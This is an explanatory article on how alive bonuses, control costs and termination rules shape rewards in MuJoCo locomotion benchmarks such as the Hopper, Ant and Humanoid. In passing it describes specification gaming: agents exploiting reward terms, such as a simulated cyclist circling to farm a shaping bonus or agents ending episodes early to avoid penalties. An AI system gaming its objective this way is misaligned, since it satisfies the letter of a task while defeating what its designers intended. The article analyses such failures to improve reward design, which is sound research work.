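# Alive Bonuses and Control Costs in Simulated Locomotion Benchmarks

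## How a locomotion benchmark turns a task into a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Walking is one of its standard exercises. Researchers put a jointed body into a physics simulator and let a learning program drive the motors, without showing it how to walk. They calculate the reward with a formula that usually adds points for forward speed, adds a fixed number of points for every moment the body has not fallen (the alive bonus), and subtracts points for effort (the control cost). A separate rule ends the attempt when the body falls over.

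Those few terms represent the whole task of learning to walk, and they can represent it badly. Some weights give the highest reward for standing still or for falling over at once. Under other weights, walking earns the most reward but is so hard to learn that training produces some other behaviour.

Much of the evidence comes from one family of benchmarks that runs on the physics engine MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact). Researchers access these benchmarks through Gymnasium, a software library that the Farama Foundation maintains. The Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to running as a three-dimensional humanoid. According to its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the tasks date from 2016 and have been used in "hundreds if not thousands of academic papers", although the robot models are older (about 2012) and not realistic.

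### Steps, episodes and returns

The Hopper, for example, is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot. At every step of 0.008 simulated seconds, the learning program, or agent, receives an observation, which is eleven numbers that describe the height of the torso, the joint angles and the velocities. It then outputs an action, which is three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the three joints. The simulator calculates how the body moves and returns a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to a stop, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training means trying out the current policy with some random variation, then adjusting the network to increase the return.

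Most training algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards rather than the plain sum. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by dᵗ, where the discount factor d is a number just below 1. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with d = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting also makes the total of an endless stream of rewards finite. A reward of 1 on every step, forever, adds up to 1 + d + d² + … = 1/(1 − d), which is 100 when d = 0.99.

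An episode can end because the body has fallen or because time has run out, and a learning algorithm has to treat the two differently. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* uses "terminated" when the agent has completed or failed the task, and "truncated" when an outside limit, here 1,000 steps, ends the episode. The limit exists for practical reasons, such as keeping an agent from wandering in circles forever, and the Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* treats it as separate from the task.

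The difference between termination and truncation matters when an algorithm estimates value. Many algorithms estimate the value of a situation as the reward on this step plus d times the estimated value of the next situation. After a termination, that next value is zero because a fallen body receives no more reward. After a truncation, the body may still be running well, so an algorithm that uses zero in effect treats a good runner at step 1,000 as a fallen one. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the corrected formula. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found in *Learning to Locomote*, a study of how the design of such tasks affects training, that the correction brought significant improvements, especially on the Ant and the HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often.

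### The common formula and its weights

Six of the Gymnasium robots have to travel forward, and their rewards share one form. On each step,

reward = b + w × v − c × (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Here b is the alive bonus, v the forward speed in metres per second, w the weight on speed, a₁ to aₙ the numbers that make up the action, and c the weight on effort. Moving backwards makes the speed term negative. Because the effort term squares each torque, one torque of 1 carries the same penalty as four torques of 0.5.

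The defaults below are for version 5, the current version, and come from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant*, *Humanoid*, *Half Cheetah* and *Swimmer* pages. The control cost is largest when every number in the action is at its limit.

| Robot | Alive bonus b | Forward weight w | Control weight c | Actions and range | Largest control cost per step | Does a fall end the episode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
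| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 3, within ±1 | 0.003 | Yes: torso below 0.7 m or tilted beyond 0.2 rad |
| Walker2D | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 6, within ±1 | 0.006 | Yes: torso outside 0.8–2.0 m or tilted beyond 1 rad |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 8, within ±1 | 4.0 | Only if the torso leaves 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 17, within ±0.4 | 0.272 | Yes: torso outside 1.0–2.0 m |
| HalfCheetah | none | 1 | 0.1 | 6, within ±1 | 0.6 | No |
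| Swimmer | none | 1 | 0.0001 | 2, within ±1 | 0.0002 | No |

(The Ant and Humanoid formulas also subtract a charge for contact forces, which the table leaves out.)

The weights are not standardized across robots. A Hopper that applies maximum torque at every joint loses only 0.003 points per step against an alive bonus of 1, so the control cost hardly affects its reward. For an Ant, which gets the same bonus, maximum torque costs 4 points per step. The rules for falling also differ. The Hopper's episode ends at a tilt of about 11 degrees, while the Ant's rule depends only on torso height, so an Ant lying on its back can still count as healthy.

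The Farama Foundation recommends starting the control weight at 0 for a new robot and raising it as needed. In its examples, it puts models of real four-legged robots into the Ant task and replaces the default weight of 0.5 with 0.001 for the ANYmal B and 0.05 for the smaller Unitree Go1.

### Among survivors the bonus cancels

Two policies that both keep the body up for all T steps of an episode collect the same total bonus, which is bT without discounting or b(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d) with it. The difference between their returns therefore depends only on speed and effort. A Hopper that hops forward without falling earns a higher return than one that stands, and the margin is the same whether the bonus is 1 or 500.

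*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) compared training with and without early termination, and removed the alive bonus during training to make the scores comparable. If no episode ends early, every policy earns the same bonus (1,000 on the Hopper and Walker2D, 5,000 on the Humanoid), so the scores can't be compared with those from training with termination. A Humanoid also collects 5,000 for standing still, which looks like a respectable score to anyone who sees only the number.

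So the bonus can change the order of two policies only if one of them falls sooner than the other.

### When falling at once pays best

A fallen body earns zero from then on, which is a punishment only if staying up would have earned more than zero. Suppose the agent expects to lose an average of m points on every further step, whatever it does. With discount factor d, n more steps are then worth −m(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d). This is negative for every n and becomes more negative as n grows, so the agent's best choice is to end the episode immediately.

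The condition concerns all future rewards, so a few steps with negative reward can be worth taking if they lead to steps with positive reward. Early in training, however, the agent has not yet found those later steps. If the control cost of its random actions exceeds the alive bonus, all its experience is evidence in favor of falling quickly.

In the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, the robotics researcher Irpan (2018) describes a case of this kind. A coworker was training an agent to navigate a room, and leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty. Positive reward was hard to get and negative reward was plentiful, and the final policy ended its episodes early. Irpan heard the story second-hand and had seen no video, so it is an anecdote, but the result is unsurprising because ending an episode early avoids further negative reward.

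Better evidence comes from *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019), which used a system simple enough to plot in full. The task was to balance a pendulum upright. The motor's torque was θ times the angle of lean, and θ was the policy's only adjustable number. Each step cost the square of the angle plus a weight times the square of the torque. When the researchers plotted the average cost of an episode against θ, the best value was about −0.1, where the motor pushes back gently against the lean. When they ended episodes once the pendulum leaned beyond 2 radians, a new dip in the cost appeared at θ = 0.5, because there the motor drives the pendulum over and no further costs are added. An alive bonus removed the dip. A penalty for termination or a reward that is never negative can also counter it. Hämäläinen and colleagues thought this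 danger had received too little emphasis in earlier literature.

Alive bonuses are still in everyday use. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots locomotion from human motion, includes a constant survival reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive.

### What a risk of falling costs

A bonus large enough to stop the agent from falling on purpose can also stop it from moving. Suppose that standing is perfectly safe and earns b per step. Moving earns g more per step, where g is the payment for speed less the extra effort, but each step carries a probability p of a fall. Standing forever is worth

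V(stand) = b/(1 − d)

A moving agent earns b + g now. With probability 1 − p it is still up afterwards and faces the same prospect one step later:

V(move) = b + g + d(1 − p) × V(move), and so V(move) = (b + g)/(1 − d + dp)

Moving is worth more when (b + g)(1 − d) > b(1 − d + dp). The term b(1 − d) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

g/b > dp/(1 − d)

With b = 1, d = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.0099/0.01, so g must exceed 0.99. For the Hopper, which has a forward weight of 1 and negligible control cost, this corresponds to a speed of about one metre per second. A fall forfeits future bonuses worth db/(1 − d) = 99 points, so a 1% chance of falling carries an expected loss of 0.99 points.

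This derivation assumes that the agent still receives the bonus on the step when it falls. Gymnasium worked that way until version 5, when the Farama Foundation fixed it as a bug. Without that final bonus, the threshold changes only slightly, to p/(1 − d), or 1.00 in the example.

A 1% risk per step is high, since the hopper would fall after 100 steps on average, or 0.8 seconds. Reducing the risk to 0.1% lowers the threshold to 0.099. A larger bonus raises the threshold. At the Humanoid's bonus of 5, a walker with a 1% risk needs g above 4.95. With a forward weight of 1.25, that means moving at nearly 4 metres per second, before subtracting the control cost.

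The discount factor matters as much as the bonus, and it can make the training objective favor different behavior from the published score. Benchmark scores usually add up rewards without discounting, so a hopper that stands for a 1,000-step episode scores 1,000 points. A moving hopper with p = 0.01 survives for about 100 steps on average and needs g above 9 to beat that score. At g = 2, an agent trained with d = 0.99 earns more discounted reward by moving than by standing (151 points against 100), but its average benchmark score is only 300. These figures are rough guides because the speed and risk of falling vary in real gaits.

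### Why a constant is harmless in one task and decisive in another

The alive bonus is a constant added to the reward on every healthy step. If all episodes have the same length, adding k to the reward on every step raises every policy's return by k(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor and T is the number of steps, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The HalfCheetah and the Swimmer never terminate early, so an alive bonus would not change which policy is best for them.

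When episodes can end early, we replace T with N, the number of steps the policy survives. The addition becomes k(1 − dᴺ)/(1 − d), which differs between policies, so a positive constant favours long episodes and a negative one favours short ones.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or feedback, includes a very simple task in which adding a constant to every reward reverses the best policy. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. In one version every reward is −1, so the best policy is to end the episode immediately. Adding 2 to each reward gives the other version, where every reward is +1 and the best policy is never to enter the third state.

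Mathematically, an episode that has terminated can be treated as continuing forever in a state with zero reward. A designer who adds a constant "to every reward" adds it to the steps before the fall but not to the zeros after it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addresses the same problem in a setting where a program infers a score for each action from human preferences. The preferences don't determine an added constant, but the choice of constant can affect whether ending the episode is desirable. One solution the paper offers is to include the zero-reward steps after termination explicitly.

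### The shaping theorem

Adding terms to a reward to make a task easier to learn is called reward shaping, and there is a classic theorem about which additions are safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer may add, for a move from state s to state s′, any amount of the form

F = d × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. Policies that were best before remain best. They also proved a converse: any other addition may make an inferior policy come out on top, unless the designer knows more about the task in question. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe too.) Later work has built on both halves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthened the converse, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterised the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

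*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem (Klassen, 2016), gives an example of what the formula prevents. A cyclist loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now nets +2 and a step back −1, so the cyclist gains a point on every round trip and scores best by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm saw nearly the same behaviour in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the cyclist still gains the 3 points on a step forward but loses them on the step back. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

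The theorem works because the potentials cancel along the way: whatever one step adds for the state it reaches, the next step subtracts for leaving it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out what remains after an episode of N steps:

shaped return = original return + dᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The agent's actions don't affect the potential of the first state, but they do affect the other leftover term, because they determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 points and the other 100. If the 0-point ending has a potential of 1,000 and the 100-point ending has a potential of 10, the shaped reward favours the 0-point ending for any discount factor above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends fixes this.

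A constant bonus fits this scheme exactly if the potential is −b/(1 − d) in every state. Then F = −db/(1 − d) + b/(1 − d) = b on every step, which is the alive bonus. If episodes never end, the leftover term shrinks to zero and the bonus is harmless by the theorem. If a fall ends the episode, the fallen state must have potential zero, so the formula gives a reward of b/(1 − d) on the final step. With b = 1 and d = 0.99, the robot would receive 100 points for the step on which it falls, whereas the benchmarks give 1 or 0. The extra 99 points would exactly offset the discounted future bonuses that the robot loses by falling.

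Nobody designing a walking task would want that compensation, since it would remove the incentive to stay up. The alive bonus is therefore part of the task definition, and its size sets how much extra speed would make up for a fall. Reda and colleagues call the survival bonus a critical form of reward shaping. It does help training, but it lacks the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, observes that most successful robot rewards also lack this guarantee. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately gives it up in one stage of its method to speed up learning more.

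### A wrong reward or a stuck learner

When a simulated robot stands still although its designer wanted it to walk, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training.

When a reward is misspecified, the highest-scoring behaviour is not the intended one. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its objective as written but not as intended, and they attributed these failures to the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. A better algorithm does not help and may well do harm, because it can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

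A local optimum is a behaviour that small changes only make worse, although some quite different behaviour would score higher. It can occur even when the reward is perfectly good. Even before the termination rule was added, the pendulum's cost had a second dip near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs straight down and the motor does nothing, as well as its lowest point at θ ≈ −0.1. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this second dip to a simulated humanoid resting on the ground, a behaviour that too large a penalty on effort easily produces. An algorithm that only moves downhill in cost will end up there if it starts on the wrong side of the hump between the two dips. Better exploration or a different starting point can solve the problem without changing the reward. Irpan considers this failure much more common and calls reward hacking the exception, though this is a practitioner's impression rather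 than a count.

Researchers can tell a wrong reward from stuck training by using the same reward formula to score the intended gait, taken from another training run or built by hand by an engineer. If the gait scores higher than the behaviour that training produced, the reward ranked the two correctly and the training got stuck. If it scores lower, the reward is wrong. One unintended behaviour that outscores the gait is enough to prove misspecification, but failing to find one proves very little, which is one reason researchers have looked for ways to compare reward functions directly.

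The same reward formula can leave a Hopper in a local optimum or be misspecified, depending on the risk of falling and the gain from moving. A Hopper that never falls should hop, even slowly, because it collects the same alive bonus whether it hops or stands. A beginner with a 1% risk of falling per step should stand unless it already travels at a metre per second. To learn reliable hopping, a standing agent must first hop clumsily, which scores worse than either standing or hopping reliably. An agent that keeps standing is therefore in a local optimum, even though the reward ranks the gaits correctly. But if the body is so unstable that every gait has at least a 1% risk of falling per step and gains at most half a point per step, standing is the best policy and the reward is misspecified.

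## The Ant, where moving can cost more than survival pays

The Ant is a round torso on four legs, with two motorised joints in each leg. It stands 75 cm tall and weighs only 910 grams. Its control cost is by far the highest of the six robots that have to travel forward, and can reach four times its alive bonus. The earlier version it is based on, published in 2015, had the same reward terms in very different proportions.

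### The offsets of 2015

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced a way to make policy updates less noisy and tried it on a simulated biped and a simulated quadruped. The Ant descends from the quadruped. The rewards per step were

biped: v − 0.00001 × |u|² − 0.00001 × |f|² + 0.2

quadruped: v − 0.000001 × |u|² − 0.001 × |f|² + 0.05

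Here v is the forward speed, |u|² the sum of the squared joint torques, and |f|² the sum of the squared impact forces. An episode ended after 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, or earlier if the centre of mass dropped below 0.8 m (biped) or 0.2 m (quadruped).

The constants 0.2 and 0.05 are alive bonuses, though the paper doesn't call them that. Schulman and colleagues explain that they encourage longer episodes, because the quadratic penalties might otherwise teach the robot to end each episode as quickly as possible. A third task in the same paper, in which a biped lying on its back has to get up, has no offset. The biped is penalized at every time step for torque and for the distance of its head from a height of 1.5 m, so its reward can never be positive. But the rule about falling applies only to the two walking tasks, so this biped can't avoid penalties by ending the episode early and doesn't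 need an offset.

The effort penalties for the 2015 quadruped and the Ant are in different units. The 2015 formula penalises torques, while the Ant's penalises actions between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by a gear ratio to get torques. *Continual Learning of Control Primitives* (2020), which trained a deliberately weakened Ant, gives the standard torque range as ±120. If the 2015 quadruped had the same motors, an action a produced a torque of 120a and a penalty of 0.000001 × (120a)² = 0.0144a². The Ant's penalty is now 0.5a², about 35 times as large. This factor is inversely proportional to the square of the gear ratio, so at a ratio of 150 it would be about 22.

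Duan, Chen and colleagues (2016) used an intermediate version in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*. They kept the bonus of 0.05 and set the control weight to 0.005. For the contact term, they clipped each contact force to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, and used a weight of 0.0005. The current Ant has the same contact term, but its bonus is 20 times as large and its control weight is 100 times as large.

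The table compares the three. The squared norm of an action is the sum of the squares of its eight numbers, so it ranges from 0 to 8. The 2015 column assumes a gear ratio of 120, the 2016 column assumes actions between −1 and 1, and all figures exclude contact forces.

| | Schulman and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Gymnasium Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive bonus per step | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Cost of full torque per step | 0.12 | 0.04 | 4 |
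| Average cost of random actions per step | 0.04 | 0.013 | 1.33 |
| Speed at which a gait of squared norm 4 beats standing | 0.06 m/s | 0.02 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Return for standing through a full episode | 100 | 25 | 1,000 |

Between the 2015 Ant and the current one, the alive bonus and the weight on control cost grew by similar factors, so the balance between them changed little. Forward speed kept its weight of 1, so it now counts for less relative to both. The bonus equalled the reward for moving forward at 5 centimetres per second in 2015, and now equals the reward for moving at 1 metre per second. The Ant's documentation page gives no reason for the increase.

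### The price of a step

An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If it draws each of the eight numbers evenly from −1 to 1, the average square of each is 1/3, and the average control cost is 0.5 × 8/3 = 1.33 per step. Random actions produce no forward speed on average, so after the bonus the Ant loses a third of a point per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these losses add up to −33 over an endless episode. By the break-even rule for falling, an agent that cannot expect a better return should end its episode at once, which is the behaviour the 2015 offset was meant to prevent.

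The Ant can also move less. Random actions between −0.87 and 0.87 incur an average control cost equal to the bonus, and smaller ones leave a positive net reward. With the motors off, the Ant receives the full bonus, about 1,000 points per episode. Training can reach this point without discovering a new behavior, because every small reduction in torque raises the reward a little.

The control cost also penalises exploration. If a policy adds independent noise with standard deviation s to the average action for each joint, the expected control cost is half the squared norm of the average action plus 4s². Noise of 0.5 per joint subtracts 1 point per step, as much as the whole alive bonus, while noise of 0.1 subtracts 0.04. In the networks that Duan and colleagues trained, the size of the noise was an adjustable parameter, so an agent can raise its reward by exploring less before it has found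 a gait.

When two policies both survive, they receive the same alive bonus, so a gait beats standing only if its speed in metres per second exceeds half the squared norm of its actions. A gait with a squared norm of 4, which corresponds to a root-mean-square torque of about 71% of the maximum, must therefore exceed 2 metres per second. At 1 metre per second it earns 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 points per step and finishes the episode 1,000 points behind an Ant that never moved. At full torque the break-even speed is 4 metres per second. Halving every torque cuts the control cost to a quarter, so reducing the squared norm from 4 to 1 lowers the break-even speed from 2 to 0.5 metres per second.

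The penalty for contact forces barely matters in this comparison. The current version uses 78 force values, each clipped to ±1, so the penalty cannot exceed 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step. The practical limit is probably lower. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, GitHub user JamesKCS (2022) printed the range of each force value over a million random steps. Only 54 were ever nonzero, which would cap the penalty at 0.027.

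Whether the reward is wrong depends on the task. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes the default task as moving forward as quickly as possible. The Farama Foundation sets the Ant's reward threshold, the score that marks the task as solved, at 6,000. Over 1,000 steps, that requires an average of 6 points per step. The alive bonus supplies 1 of these, so the reward for speed must exceed the control cost by 5. The Farama Foundation considers current training algorithms able to solve even the hardest tasks in the set. A fast run therefore scores about six times as much as standing still, so the reward ranks the two correctly for the stated task, and an Ant that stands still is stuck in a local optimum. The same weights could easily be misspecified for a designer who wanted a steady walk at 1 metre per second.

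### A robot that can hardly fall

Standing is also unusually safe for this robot. The episode ends when the height of the torso's centre leaves the range from 0.2 to 1.0 m. The torso is a ball 0.50 m across, as Lupu and colleagues note in comparing the simulated robot with their physical one. Even when the ball lies on the floor, its centre is 0.25 m up, so the Ant can't drop below the lower limit unless its torso sinks into the simulated ground.

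The readings that JamesKCS printed confirm this, although they were collected for another purpose. Over the million random steps, the torso's height ranged from 0.231 m to 1.227 m, so every episode that ended because of height ended because the Ant had risen too high. The orientation readings included a half turn about a horizontal axis, which means that the Ant was sometimes upside down, and it still received its bonus.

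To escape a negative reward by ending the episode, an agent must therefore leap, which takes effort. Going limp is easier, requires no balance, and earns 1 point per step. The danger that Schulman and colleagues described is mathematically possible, but with this body the Ant is more likely to do nothing.

*Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) replaced the rule for its Ant experiments, ending an episode only after the Ant had been upside down, with its torso tilted more than 2.7 radians, for a full second. This gave the Ant a chance to recover from a fall. The same experiments set the control cost, contact cost and alive bonus to zero, leaving forward progress as the only source of reward.

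### What a score of 1,000 shows

Three different Ants can score about 1,000 points. One never moves. Another runs for the whole episode at 2 metres per second with a squared action norm of 4, so its control cost cancels its forward reward. A third runs at 5 metres per second with a squared norm of 2 and scores 5 points per step, but after 200 steps it leaps out of the permitted range and the episode ends. A published average near 1,000 could come from any of these behaviours, or from a mixture across training runs.

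The forward reward alone would distinguish the three, with totals of 0, 2,000 and 1,000. Gymnasium returns the individual reward terms alongside the sum, so researchers can report the forward reward without computing it separately. According to the Farama Foundation, the field for the control cost sometimes contained the contact cost instead before version 5.

The total was much easier to interpret with the smaller bonus used in 2016. A motionless Ant scored at most 25 points in a 500-step episode. The best algorithm that Duan and colleagues tested averaged 730 over all of training. At least 705 of those points had to come from speed, which implies an average of 1.4 metres per second or more. Three of the weaker algorithms averaged 18, 39 and 49, and random actions scored 13. Those Ants may have stood still or shuffled, but their scores were clearly low. Under the current reward, an Ant that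 does equally little gets 1,000.

### Agents that stood still

Duan and colleagues anticipated this problem even with their small bonus. They wrote that, because they penalised both effort and falling, a robot that can't yet move far without falling faces apparent local optima, such as staying at the origin or diving forward slowly.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports that the larger bonuses led its algorithm, ARS, to policies that stood still for a thousand steps. ARS makes random changes to a simple policy and follows the ones that score well. The problem arose on the OpenAI Gym tasks with a survival bonus, which were the Hopper, Walker2D, Ant and Humanoid. The paper calls the stationary policies likely local optima and does not single out the Ant. Its remedy was to subtract the bonus during training.

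That remedy works because clumsy early attempts at moving end too soon to collect the whole bonus. An Ant that gains half a point per step from moving but leaps out of range after 200 steps scores 300 with the bonus, far below the 1,000 for standing still. Without the bonus, it scores 100 and standing still scores 0, so the search favors moving.

An experiment in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) comes close to isolating the bonus. The paper studies a reward for reaching unfamiliar places, and its comparisons include an Ant trained on the task reward plus a constant 1 per step. In the videos, the Ant trained without the constant behaved randomly and its episodes ended quickly. The Ant trained with the constant survived longer but hardly moved, while the Ant with the curiosity reward travelled around. These are observations from video rather than measurements, but they agree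 with the arithmetic, since a constant reward for each step survived teaches the Ant to survive.

The clearest case comes from *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022), which trained the controller and the shape of the robot's body together. On sloping ground, seven of eight training runs ended with an Ant that balanced on the incline without moving forward. According to the paper, the controller could not make most of the sampled bodies move during a warm-up phase, so it learned the safer option of making them all stand. The search then drifted towards large designs that could balance with little energy but were even harder to move.

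A simple change to the training reward got all eight runs moving, and all eight then beat the competing methods when scored with the original reward. Walking therefore scored higher than standing under the original reward, so the seven motionless Ants had been stuck in a local optimum.

### Contact forces that read zero

The Ant's reward also changed several times by accident. In June 2019 another GitHub user, pratikac (2019), reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that 84 of the Ant's 111 observations were always zero. These were the contact forces, which should not all be zero when a robot is standing on the ground. MuJoCo 2.0, an update to the physics engine, had stopped calling the function that filled in these values by default. The Humanoid had the same fault. Both robots' rewards include a penalty for contact forces, so both had silently lost a term.

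In the discussion under pratikac's report, the maintainers favoured staying with the older MuJoCo. Other users asked what the fault meant for published results. One reply was that scores from different MuJoCo versions could not be compared, but comparisons between algorithms on the same version remained valid. Another user objected that the better algorithm under MuJoCo 2.0 might be the worse one under 1.5. The fault's direct effect on the Ant's score was small, at most about 40 points per episode. That figure does not include any effect on learning from the loss of the agent's contact-force readings.

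The fault was still there in February 2022, when JamesKCS ran 10 million random steps with MuJoCo 2.1 and every contact reading was zero. A shorter run with MuJoCo 1.5 gave readings across the whole range from −1 to 1.

Version 4 of the tasks, also from 2022, made the Ant's contact forces optional and switched them off by default in both the observations and the reward. According to Gym's *0.24.0* release notes, switching them on had produced significantly worse performance. In December 2022 a bug report, copied in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, pointed out that the experiment behind this decision had compared two different reward functions, since the contact cost was subtracted only when the forces were on. A maintainer agreed that the original justification was wrong, apologised and promised new experiments.

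An Ant that behaves identically scores lower when contact is penalized. But the clipping limits that difference to about 40 points per episode, so a large gap would need another explanation, such as the network's 84 extra inputs. The release notes give no figure for the "worse performance", and without one it is impossible to tell how much of it came from the penalty.

The Farama Foundation announced version 5 on 4 October 2024. This version restored the contact cost to the Ant's default reward, though users can still set its weight to zero. The announcement also mentions a contact cost that had previously always been 0. This presumably refers to the Humanoid, because users of version 4 could switch on the Ant's contact cost. Versions 2 and 3 remained available for reproducing past research, but the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* mark them as deprecated.

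Version 5 also stopped giving the Ant its one-point alive bonus on the unhealthy step that ends an episode. The Farama Foundation reports that learning was faster after the fix. The change makes ending an episode less attractive, but it is too small to alter the Ant's basic choices. An untrained agent that expects a return of −33 from continuing still has reason to end the episode, and a motionless one still receives 1,000.

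None of these versions touched the control weight of 0.5 or the bonus of 1, which decide whether moving pays.

### New rewards for the same body

Some later work lets the user choose the weights. The Farama Foundation's *mo ant*, a variant for research on multiple objectives, returns the forward speed, the sideways speed and the control cost as separate numbers. An experimenter can then try several weights for the control cost without redefining the task.

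Lupu and colleagues went further and rewarded only progress. They built a real four-legged robot modelled on the Ant, a third of its size, and had it walk back and forth in a marked circle. The reward on each step is the distance the robot has moved in the current target direction, which reverses when the robot leaves the circle. There is no alive bonus or control cost, and the episode never ends. Standing still therefore gives zero reward, and any progress gives more. Two different algorithms learned competent walking on the physical robot in about an hour. The robot's motors follow position commands, whereas the simulated Ant's actions are torques, so the experiment is not a controlled test of the reward. It does show that a robot of this shape can learn to walk without an alive bonus or a control cost.

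Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026), in *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, took the opposite course and ported the Ant's reward to another robot. Theirs is a simulated "spider" assembled from modules, with eight hinges like the Ant's. As printed, their formula is

reward = v − 0.5 × ‖a‖ − 0.0005 × ‖F‖

where ‖a‖ is the norm of the action, the square root of its squared norm, and ‖F‖ the norm of the contact forces. It has no alive bonus. They trained some controllers on this reward and others on speed alone, then scored each group on both.

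Each controller was either an ordinary neural network or a set of coupled oscillators, which produce rhythmic movement by themselves. An evolutionary algorithm (CMA-ES) trained both kinds, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) trained only the networks. The table gives the results for the best architecture in each group.

| Controller and training | Ant reward, trained on Ant reward | Ant reward, trained on speed | Speed score, trained on Ant reward | Speed score, trained on speed |
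|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillators, CMA-ES | 117.34 | 113.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Networks, CMA-ES | 80.78 | 86.02 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Networks, PPO | −0.23 | 97.69 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

(The paper's caption gives the two rewards in the opposite order for the cross-scores. The magnitudes fit only the reading used here, since speed scores lie below 1 and successful Ant-reward scores near 100.)

The networks that PPO trained on the ported reward practically stood still and scored −0.23. Networks that PPO trained on speed alone, with no penalty for effort, scored 97.69 on the ported reward. That reward therefore scored moving far above standing still, but PPO failed to learn to move when trained on it. Godin-Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty on large movements, which makes early learning harder. The oscillators avoided this problem because they have, in the paper's words, "a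 very hard time not generating rhythmic patterns". Among the networks trained by CMA-ES, only the simplest, with no hidden layer, achieved meaningful scores on the ported reward.

Since standing earned nothing here, the experiment also shows that a robot can get stuck without an alive bonus. A penalty for effort is enough to cause this if it applies before the learner has found a way to move forward.

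The printed formula may make the trap worse than it is in the original Ant. The original squares the action's norm, so an action of norm 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.005. Without the square, the penalty is 0.05, ten times as large. The two formulas agree at a norm of 1, and above that the original penalty is larger. The port therefore penalizes the small movements of an untrained policy more and a vigorous gait less. PPO's failure is good evidence about the ported reward, but the same networks might have started moving under the Ant's original control cost.

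## The Humanoid and Walker2D, where standing still pays well

On the Ant, an agent that moves can lose more through the control cost than it gains from speed. On the Humanoid, a three-dimensional figure with two legs, two arms and 17 motorised joints, the control cost is at most 0.272 points per step, which is small compared with the alive bonus of 5. Moving is risky there because the agent may fall and lose the rest of the bonus.

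### The price of a fall

A step lasts 0.015 seconds, according to the Farama Foundation, so a full episode of 1,000 steps covers 15 seconds of simulated time. A Humanoid that stands for the whole episode earns nearly 5,000 points, after a small penalty for the torques that keep it balanced. With a forward weight of 1.25, each metre travelled earns 1.25/0.015, or about 83 points. Standing for 15 seconds therefore earns about as much as moving forward 60 metres.

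A walking Humanoid also collects the bonus, but only until it falls. At a speed of v metres per second, it earns 5 + 1.25v points per step before control costs, so it needs 5,000/(5 + 1.25v) steps to match the 5,000 points of one that stands still. At 2 metres per second, that is 667 steps, or 10 seconds. Using maximum torque throughout would raise it to 692 steps. The Walker2D, a flat figure with a torso and two legs, has a bonus of 1 and a forward weight of 1, which makes standing still less attractive.

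| Speed | Steps a Humanoid must stay up to match standing | Steps a Walker2D must stay up to match standing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 800 | 500 |
| 2 m/s | 667 | 333 |
| 4 m/s | 500 | 200 |

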